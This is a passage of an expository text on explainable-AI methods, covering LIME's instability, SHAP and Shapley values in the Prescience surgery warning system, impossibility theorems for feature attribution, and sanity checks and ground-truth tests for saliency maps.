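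Kernel width causes a less visible problem. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights the copies by closeness. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found in *GLIME* that these weights are a main cause of the noise at the default width for images, 0.25. If an image has 20 patches, a typical random copy hides ten of them, so its weight is exp(−10/0.25²) = exp(−160), or about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a copy with one hidden patch has a weight of only about 10⁻⁷. If each patch has an even chance of being hidden, only about 2 copies in 100,000 hide one patch or none, so almost every copy has practically no weight.

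In one of their examples, two runs of LIME with 16,384 copies each produced sets of important patches with an overlap below 0.4, where 1 would mean identical sets. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran LIME 100 times on one prediction from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 artificial cases in each run. Each run listed the five most important features, but only three features appeared in every list, and even their order varied. A doctor who ran LIME twice on the same prediction could get two different lists of reasons for it.

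LIME is not always this unstable. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports running LIME ten times on each of 100 images, with the patches held fixed. The rankings of the top ten patches agreed, on average, at 0.889 out of 1. These studies used different data, settings and measures of agreement, so their figures don't give a single error rate for LIME, but they are a reason to run it more than once before relying on the result.

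More copies also help. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) proved in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that LIME's explanation of an image settles towards a fixed limit as the number of copies grows. But each copy requires another run of the model, and the limit still depends on the patches. For linear models, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed in *Explaining the Explainer* that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's true ones, but that a poor choice of settings can make LIME miss important features.

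### Repairs

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly 50 variants of LIME. Zhou and colleagues use a statistical test to decide when LIME has enough samples to choose the next feature reliably. Tan and colleagues generate mostly copies close to the original and count them equally, instead of generating distant copies and then ignoring them. *Green LIME* (2025) replaces random samples with planned ones, as in a designed experiment. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces the linear surrogate with a curved one and reports lower errors than LIME's on tabular data, though a curved surrogate is harder to summarise in a few weights.

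It is hard to tell which repair is best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the variants, and many papers compare their method only with the original LIME.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) set a different goal for the explanation. They start from probabilistic explanations, which give a few facts that make the model's output very likely. In one of their examples, a model approves a loan, and the explanation is that the applicant's income is at least 65,000 and debts are at most 30% of income. If 2% of comparable applicants who meet both conditions would be refused, the explanation has a relevance error of 0.02. Unlike a LIME weight, this number measures how often the stated reasons would fail to lead to approval.

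Their probabilistic linear explanations also give the size and direction of each effect. If a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%, the explanation might be that low debts contribute −3 percentage points and a short credit history contributes +11. The contributions must add up exactly to the model's output, and the explanation may use at most k features. LIME does not require an exact total, so the surrogate in the second two-patch example could predict 0.70 for an image that the classifier scored at 0.90. In tests by Koriche and colleagues, LIME systematically failed to reproduce the prediction it was explaining.

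For these linear explanations, the relevance error measures how much the model's output varies among inputs to which the explanation gives the same total. Minimising it exactly is computationally intractable for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues instead minimise the fidelity error, which is a quarter of the average squared gap between the explanation's output and the model's on random nearby inputs. They prove that the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ times the fidelity error. A larger σ keeps the samples closer to the original input, the opposite of its effect in LIME. With two features (k = 2), the multiplier is about 1.10 at σ = 3 and rises to 4 at σ = 0, when the samples come from the whole input space.

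Their methods had lower relevance errors than LIME throughout these tests, although LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error because its contributions didn't have to add up to the prediction. The comparison favours their methods because they are designed to reduce relevance error. The user still has to decide how to turn the input into features and how local the explanation should be. If one feature combined the snow and the dog, even an explanation with no error would not show a student which of them led the classifier to label the husky a wolf.

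## A warning during surgery divided into contributions

Prescience, a warning system for operating theatres, divides each prediction into contributions that add up to it, which LIME's weights need not do. It estimates the risk that a patient under anaesthesia will develop hypoxaemia, or low blood oxygen, and shows how much each feature raised or lowered that risk. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes the system, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study in 2018. An ordinary monitor shows a fall in oxygen only once it has begun, so a few minutes' warning could give the anaesthetist time to prevent it.

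The researchers used records of 53,126 operations at two hospitals and counted an oxygen saturation of 92% or lower as hypoxaemia. They trained one model to estimate, before surgery, the risk of hypoxaemia at any point in the operation, and a second to estimate, during surgery, the risk in the next five minutes. They trained the second model on about 8 million moments during surgery, using 3,905 features, including recent oxygen levels, drug doses, age and weight. Both models add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The second has 1,242 trees, far too many for a person to follow.

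In one sample display, the patient's odds of hypoxaemia are 2.4 times normal. This is the product of a high body mass index, which multiplies the odds by 1.9, a low tidal volume (the amount of gas in each breath), by 1.4, a normal pulse, by 0.75, and all other factors together, by 1.2. Prescience adds the natural logarithms of these effects, here 0.64 + 0.34 − 0.29 + 0.18 = 0.87, which is the logarithm of 2.4. The researchers preferred this scale because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which makes adding effects awkward.

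### What five anaesthetists gained

Five practising anaesthetists judged recorded cases, 198 from before surgery and 523 from moments during it. For each case, they estimated how the patient's risk compared with normal. They had Prescience's help on about half the cases and only the original data on the rest. Two groups of doctors had help on opposite halves, and no doctor judged the same case twice.

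The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that someone rates a random case that led to hypoxaemia as riskier than a random case that didn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Prescience clearly improved the doctors' estimates, but the study design can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Doctors with help saw both the risk estimate and its explanation, while doctors without help saw neither. A doctor who copied Prescience's estimate and ignored the explanation would have scored 0.83 and 0.81, better than the doctors with help actually did. The prediction alone could therefore account for the whole gain. Lundberg and colleagues observe that when doctors departed from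 Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. A third condition, with the estimate but no explanation, would have shown whether the explanation helped doctors, misled them or made no difference.

The test also used unusual cases. About half of the operations in the first task involved hypoxaemia, as did about a third of the moments in the second. According to a University of Washington news release, the researchers chose moments that would be hard to predict, such as a sudden fall in blood oxygen after ten stable minutes. The paper's best-known estimate is that Prescience could help doctors anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year in the United States. That figure is extrapolated from these recordings and assumes that doctors now anticipate 15% of episodes.

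An explanation might still help a doctor decide what to do, but the test didn't measure that. The anaesthetists who advised the project had asked for reasons as well as predictions, like the physicians in the 1981 survey. About 20% of Prescience's risk prediction depends on drugs and settings that the anaesthetist controls. But Prescience learned from operations in which anaesthetists were already intervening, so it predicts the risk under usual care. A patient may have a low predicted risk because doctors usually act in such cases. For the same reason, a contribution of 1.4 from low tidal volume describes the model and doesn't prove that larger breaths would protect the patient.

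Lundberg and colleagues called for trials during live operations. Wang, Song and Wang (2026) reviewed research up to March 2026 in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*. They found that such models remain largely unused at the bedside, and that SHAP, the family of methods that includes Prescience's explanations, had become the dominant way to explain them.

### Averaging over every order

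The contributions Prescience computes are Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. Here the players are features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction and its baseline.

Suppose that a patient has two risk factors, A and B, and that a model gives these risks:

| Factors present | Risk |
|---|---|
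| Neither | 10 |
| A only | 20 |
| B only | 10 |
| A and B | 40 |

The patient's risk is 30 points above the baseline of 10. If A comes first, it adds 10 points and B then adds 20. If B comes first, it adds nothing and A then adds 30. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value averages each factor's contributions across both. A's contribution is (10 + 30)/2 = 20, and B's is (20 + 0)/2 = 10.

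For any number of features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, S is a set of features that does not include i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The last bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i, since the features in S can appear in |S|! orders and the ones after i in (|F| − |S| − 1)! orders.

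A doctor cannot read from these contributions what would happen if one factor went away. Removing B lowers this patient's risk by 20 points, from 40 to 20, although B's contribution is only 10. Removing A lowers it by 30. The two falls add up to 50, more than the 30 points to be explained, because both include the 20 points that arise only when A and B occur together. The Shapley value splits those 20 points equally. An anaesthetist who could treat only B, and who read B's contribution as the benefit of treatment, would expect half the reduction that the model predicts.

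Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and defended this way of dividing a prediction by three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the baseline and the contributions add up to the prediction, here 10 + 20 + 10 = 40.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input being explained contributes nothing.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its contribution does not fall. For example, if the risk with both factors rose to 50, the contributions would rise to 25 and 15.

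Lundberg and Lee present a theorem that only Shapley values have all three properties. The theorem also needs a fourth property, symmetry, which gives equal contributions to two features that have the same effect in every combination. They call symmetry redundant, but a rule that always adds A first would satisfy the other three properties while giving A 10 points and B 20. The surgery paper lists symmetry among its conditions. With symmetry included, the theorem is a good argument for using Shapley values to divide a total. But none of the four properties requires a contribution to predict what happens when someone changes a feature.

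### How SHAP approximates the values

With 20 features there are already more than a million combinations. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore tries a sample of them and fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does, but weights each combination by

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

M is the number of features, k is the number present and C(M, k) is the number of combinations of that size. With four features, the weight is 1/4 for a combination with one or three present and 1/8 for a combination with two. The weight is infinite when none or all of the features are present, so the surrogate must match both the baseline and the prediction exactly.

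In the example, the surrogate must therefore start at 10 and reach 40. Contributions of 20 and 10 again fit the two remaining cases best. The surrogate then predicts 30 for A alone and 20 for B alone, each 10 points too high. So a SHAP explanation can add up exactly and still be wrong about every other case in the table.

Some models allow shortcuts, such as a linear model with independent features, where the contribution of feature j is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]). Prescience saved time by giving related features, such as several running averages of the same signal, one joint contribution, and by using 20 typical cases in place of the whole dataset. It produced stable explanations in under five seconds.

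### What "removing" a feature means

A model that expects a tidal volume can't run without one, so SHAP treats an "absent" feature as unknown. It replaces the feature's value with values from other cases and averages the model's outputs. Someone has to choose which cases supply the replacements.

*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) shows how much this choice of baseline can matter, using the model g(x) = x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 4. If the two features are independent, the contribution of x₂ is the baseline average of x₂², minus 16. If the baseline values of x₂ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average is 13 and the contribution is −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the contribution is +12. The model and the person are the same in both cases, so a small increase in x₂ would lower the output at the same rate, 8 units per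 unit of x₂.

Correlated features cause another problem. Suppose a model assigns a risk of 30 to smokers and 10 to everyone else. It is also told whether the patient coughs, but ignores this. In the data, half of the patients smoke, and the smokers are exactly the people who cough. For a smoker with a cough, the prediction is 30 and the baseline is 20, so there are 10 points to divide.

An interventional Shapley value draws values for the missing features without regard to the known ones. If only the cough is known, the calculation still gives the patient an even chance of being a smoker, so the average output stays at 20. Smoking gets all 10 points and the cough gets none. A conditional Shapley value draws those values only from patients who match the known features. Since everyone who coughs smokes, knowing about the cough raises the average to 30, and each feature gets 5 points even though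 the model ignores the cough. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that only the interventional version guarantees a contribution of zero to a feature that the model ignores.

A drawback of the interventional version is that it runs the model on impossible patients, such as smokers who don't cough. In a hospital's data, it might combine an infant's height with an adult's weight. The model never learned from such cases and may give arbitrary outputs for them, which then affect the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an objection by Aas, Jullum and Løland that this can produce implausibly large contributions for highly correlated features. Correlation can also make the ranking of features depend on the random seed used in training, which *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) analyses.

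Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but suggested assuming that features are independent to make the calculation easier. The two versions coincide under that assumption. When features are correlated, the shortcut gives the interventional version, which the widely used *shap* software also computes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends the interventional version for debugging a model and the conditional one for measuring how useful a feature is for prediction, and asks researchers to state which they used. It also describes the interventional value as the change in the prediction if someone forced a feature to its baseline value, but this is true only when features don't interact. In the example with A and B, forcing B to its baseline changes the risk by 20, while B's Shapley value is 10.

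### The same attribution for opposite models

A contribution of zero can be especially misleading. In an example from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), a model's average output is 3/4 when neither of two features is known, 1 when only the first is known, 5/4 when only the second is known and 1 when both are. The first feature raises the average output by 1/4 if it is revealed before the second and lowers it by 1/4 if it is revealed after. Its Shapley value is the mean of these two changes, which is 0, even though the feature changes the average output in both cases.

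*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, revised for publication in 2024) proved a much more general result, which covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the prediction minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients, a method often used for images, have both properties.

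For the model f(x) = x², with input x = 1 and a baseline split equally between −1 and 1, the prediction and the average baseline output are both 1, so completeness requires an attribution of 0. The slope at x = 1 is 2. The model 2 − x² has the same prediction and attribution, but its slope there is −2. A model that always returns 1 also has the same prediction and attribution, with a slope of 0. Someone who sees only the prediction and the attribution therefore can't tell whether raising x slightly would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

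The attribution can also change while the behaviour near the input stays the same. Suppose a model follows x² near x = 1 but gives the value c at x = −1. The attribution at x = 1 is then 1 − (1 + c)/2 = (1 − c)/2. This is 1 when c = −1 and −1 when c = 3, although the slope at x = 1 is 2 in both cases.

The proof generalises this trick under two assumptions. First, the input must lie inside a range of possible values, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. If both assumptions hold, then for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model has that behaviour and receives that number as its attribution.

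Now suppose that a user wants to decide from the attribution whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models whose output rises in the stated way, that the user correctly answers "rises". Sensitivity is the corresponding probability for models whose output falls. The theorem states that

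specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both. No rule can exceed 0.5 on both, because some rising model and some falling model have the same attribution. If the rule outputs "falls" with probability h for that attribution, it is right about the falling model with probability h and about the rising one with probability 1 − h. The same argument applies to whether the output depends on a feature at all, which someone looking for a shortcut like the snow behind the huskies would want to know.

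### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The theorem is a worst-case result. For any rule, some pair of models will defeat it, but such models may be rare, and a bank or hospital isn't likely to deploy a model built to defeat SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is wider. They first consider the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in at least a quarter of these models. For example, with n = 2 and a baseline whose mean is 0 and whose mean square is 0.6, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.4a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

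They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 test inputs per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output responded. They then checked whether attributions could predict which direction of change would raise the output more and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing. These experiments suggest that the theorem matters in practice, though they cover only small networks and fairly small changes.

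Lundberg and colleagues checked Prescience in a different way. They replaced one feature at a time with values from other cases and compared the average change in the output with the feature's contribution. On the cases shown to the anaesthetists, the two agreed closely for exhaled carbon dioxide (R² = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect linear fit) and for the oxygen concentration in the inhaled gas (0.81). This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the check measured the effect of replacing a patient's value with typical ones, not the effect of raising the value slightly. The agreement is still good evidence that interactions did not badly distort these two contributions.

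A defender of SHAP could add that the attribution of 0 for x² is correct, because the function's output at that input equals the baseline average. The mistake is to read that comparison as a slope. I think this defence is mathematically right, but it rules out the way many people want to use SHAP.

### Simpler models and extra checks

The theorem does not apply to some models. In a linear model, anyone who knows a feature's value and average can calculate the slope wⱼ from the contribution wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), provided the value and average differ. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, investigated how simple a model has to be for its explanations to be informative. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the prediction alone cannot.

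By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can fit any finite set of other cases and still produce the required SHAP values by changing its output in tiny regions elsewhere. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, because a tree with at most K levels of questions has at most 2ᴷ different outputs. The limit must be fairly tight to be useful in practice. Prescience's 1,242 trees have at most six levels each, but a single equivalent tree could need up to 7,452 levels.

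Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues proved that any finite number of SHAP explanations remains uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. Their strict standard counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could make some models merely improbable. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code, where a wrong hint does little harm.

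In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose supplying more information about the model. They imagine a doctor who uses a model of heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, while a 53-year-old has a value of zero. The doctor might conclude that the first patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. This follows if the model is additive, that is, a sum of separate functions of single features. Otherwise, a change in age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise. In one of their plots, the SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients, yet the model's prediction for the patient in question falls as age increases.

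The proposed explanation card adds a direct check. It varies the age of each of the 50 most similar patients while holding everything else fixed, and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the curves are close together, the doctor can use the SHAP plot as an approximate guide to the effect of age in that group. If they are far apart, the card displays a warning against doing so. The paper also proves that if other features account for at most ε of the variance in each SHAP value within the group, an additive model can approximate the original with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. With 10 features and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01.

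### Asking the model directly

The card works because it runs the model on the changed inputs that the doctor cares about. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach more generally: define the question, then query the model until the answer is clear. In their example, the question is whether a model reacts to a watermark covering ten pixels. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 queries give an over 90% chance of detecting a reaction of more than 1% to a 5% change in the pixels, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together, so this brute-force method suits narrow questions best.

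A careful choice of baseline can turn an attribution into such a query. In the example with A and B, the baseline was a patient with neither factor. If the baseline is instead the same patient without B, A does not change, so the whole rise in risk from 20 to 40 is attributed to B. B's contribution of 20 is the reduction the anaesthetist wanted to know about. This does not conflict with the theorem, which requires part of the baseline to lie outside the region in question.

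*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) develops this idea for changes in several features at once. It explains the move from the current case to one chosen alternative, so the user no longer needs a background population. Ordinary Shapley values split the effects of interactions equally among the features involved. Aumann-SHAP instead divides the move into small steps, and a feature's share depends on whether it makes an interaction possible early on or benefits from it later.

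When an anaesthetist is considering a single adjustment during surgery, such as a larger tidal volume, Prescience could run its model again with the new value and show the new risk beside the old one. The anaesthetist would not need the prediction divided into contributions. The comparison would show exactly how the model's prediction changes, but only a trial with patients could establish whether the adjustment prevents hypoxaemia.

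## Heat maps that stay the same when the network is scrambled

Prescience could show a few contributions beside a risk score, but an image classifier has tens of thousands of pixels as features, so it needs a heat map, also called a saliency map. People tend to trust the map if it covers the object they would have pointed to. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. When they replaced trained weights with random numbers and drew the maps again, some of the maps barely changed.

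### From a prediction to a heat map

The simplest heat map uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score for a class would change if a pixel's value rose slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied this idea to image classifiers. One backward pass through the network gives the rates for all pixels. A colour pixel has three rates, one each for its red, green and blue values. The method ignores their signs and draws the largest, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

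A gradient can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. Their own method, integrated gradients, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

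IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

For images, the baseline is usually black, so the path runs through brighter and brighter copies of the picture. In practice, a program adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the path. The contributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), so the method is complete in the sense used for SHAP.

The function f = x₁x₂ outputs 6 at the input (2, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The gradient for each feature is the value of the other, so at the input it is 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Points on the straight path from the baseline to the input have the form (2α, 3α), with α going from 0 to 1. Along this path, the gradient for x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5. Multiplying this average by the change in x₁, which is 2, gives a contribution of 3. For x₂, the average gradient is 1 and the change is 3, so the contribution is also 3. The two contributions add up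 to the output of 6.

The gradient measures the effect of a small change. Raising x₁ by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the output, and raising x₂ by 0.1 adds 0.2. Integrated gradients splits the difference of 6 across the two features. Neither method gives the effect of removing a feature, since setting either one to zero would remove all 6.

Even complete methods can divide the same total differently. The function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of two numbers. At the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley value attributes half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

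Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, works with larger regions. It needs a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image to detect patterns. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid that records where its pattern appears. Grad-CAM then proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the image through the network and keeps the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer.
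2. It computes the gradient of the class score yᶜ with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. It averages the gradients over the Z cells of each map to get that map's weight, αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. It adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ).
5. It enlarges the result to the size of the image and draws it in colour.

Suppose two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −1. A cell with the values 4 and 1 gets 2 − 1 = 1 and appears on the heat map. A cell with the values 1 and 2 gets 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. In some common networks the grid has only 14 × 14 cells, so Grad-CAM can show that a cat's head mattered but not which whiskers did.

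Guided backpropagation gives sharper pictures. It works like the plain gradient but also discards negative values when the backward pass goes through a ReLU, a unit that turns negative numbers into zero. Selvaraju and colleagues found that it produced nearly identical maps for the dog and the cat in one photograph, whereas Grad-CAM picked out each animal separately. They multiplied the two methods' maps to create Guided Grad-CAM, which gave a map that was both sharp and specific to one class.

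### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a map can't help anyone debug a network if it stays the same after the network loses everything it has learned. Their main test used Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing until the whole network was random, and drew new maps at each step. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others.

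In a separate test, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data of digits and clothes, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They trained networks on the shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures. The researchers then compared the networks' heat maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

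They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from least to most important, once with the signs of the contributions and once without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local patterns of light and dark, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. Gradient maps compared with random noise scored almost exactly 0 on all four.

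The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, as their maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. In one example, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and the guided backpropagation map was virtually the same for the trained network as for one with random weights. After training on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as evidence.

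Integrated gradients had a mixed result. After several blocks of Inception were randomised, a viewer could still make out the bird in the heat map of a photograph, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high if the signs of the pixel values were ignored. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. So the network's training affected which pixels counted for or against the class, but the brightness of the map alone didn't show this. Whether Grad-CAM passed also depended partly on the measure. By SSIM, its maps for Inception stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

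### Why an edge detector can look right

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no classifier and no training data, yet its output closely resembled some of the heat maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

Part of the resemblance comes from the image itself. Integrated gradients with a black baseline multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are 0, so their contributions are 0 whatever the network does. The shape of the digit therefore appears even if the gradients are random. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers, which left the objects recognisable.

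Convolution also makes edges show up in a gradient map, even when the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby ReLUs are active. In an even patch of sky, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient.

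Such a map looks right because most test photographs show one large object in the middle, and people expect the classifier to use that object. An edge detector applied to the husky in the snow would trace its ears and muzzle but mark little of the snow, which has few edges. A person might conclude that the classifier had recognised a dog's face when it had used the snow. The edge map depends only on the photograph, so it would be the same for a good classifier, a bad one or one with random weights.

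### The task and the network also affect the result

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) agree that a useful map must depend on the model, but they dispute that the 2018 experiment showed which methods fail this requirement. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A random network may already respond to the digit, and a correct map for the trained network should also highlight it, so the two maps can match even if the method depends on the network.

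Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should use a feature that a random network would not single out. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image of a digit. They trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit, both to 99% accuracy. In another task, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the part that mattered for each trained network and differed clearly from those of a random network. The plain gradient did equally well.

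These results show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but they rest mainly on example maps and don't overturn the finding for Inception. Someone who uses guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs may still get the same map from a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if both methods pass a carefully designed test, the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

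*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, for example because the researchers removed the signs from its maps before comparing them. Results also depend on the type of network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues scored how sensitive maps were to random weights in three object detectors. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 but only 1 on the older Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation discards nothing there and is the same as the plain gradient.

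Researchers still use the randomisation test. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that recognises crop diseases. Randomising only the final classifier gave a rank correlation between old and new maps of 0.39 for Grad-CAM but 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to 0.32 or less only when earlier layers were randomised too. *FedXCrop* therefore advises caution about its finding that SmoothGrad was better at pointing to the diseased spots on the leaves.

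A map that is supposed to explain what a network has learned must pass the test, but passing does not show that the map is faithful. A program that used the network's weights only as the starting number for a random pattern would pass, because any change to the weights would produce a new pattern, yet its patterns would explain nothing. The signed maps from integrated gradients do change when the network is scrambled, but the method is still subject to the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends that researchers report a randomisation test together with separate measures of faithfulness and stability.

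### Tests with a known answer

Testing faithfulness directly requires knowing what affected the prediction. Hand-drawn outlines of objects are a poor substitute. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a classifier may rely on an object's surroundings, in which case a faithful map would score badly for highlighting areas outside the outline.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) extends an earlier test built on computer-drawn birds. Each bird has six parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail, and a program can remove one part and fill the gap with the background behind it. The part's true importance is the resulting fall in the network's output, f(x) − f(x without the part). The network's training set also includes birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resemble those it was trained on. Miró-Nicolau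 and colleagues built similar tests from silhouettes, time series and tables, and found "significant limitations" in nine widely used methods, including LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

The reference answers in this kind of test give only the effect of removing a single part. Shapley values measure something different, so even a correct Shapley value can score lower. That lower score is still right for someone who wants to know the effect of removing a part.

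Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heat maps reveal a planted shortcut. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no clue to the class. The third had no watermark. The networks from the first condition did use the shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures in which the watermark gave no clue.

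Five methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, gave any watermarked area about twice the average importance under all three conditions. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45–67% of the variation in this importance, while whether it had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3%. The maps again resembled the output of an edge detector. An engineer who saw the watermark highlighted would have had almost no way to tell whether the network had learned to rely on it.

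Some of that importance may have been correctly assigned, since a watermark can affect the output of a network trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues also ignored the signs of the contributions, although the randomisation tests had shown that the signs carry information. They did not test Grad-CAM or the plain gradient.

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested heat maps for networks that detect AI-generated photographs in online product reviews. They compared each map with three controls that don't use the network: random noise, a blob in the centre and the output of an edge detector. A map passed only if deleting the area it highlighted lowered the network's score more than deleting the area chosen by the best control.

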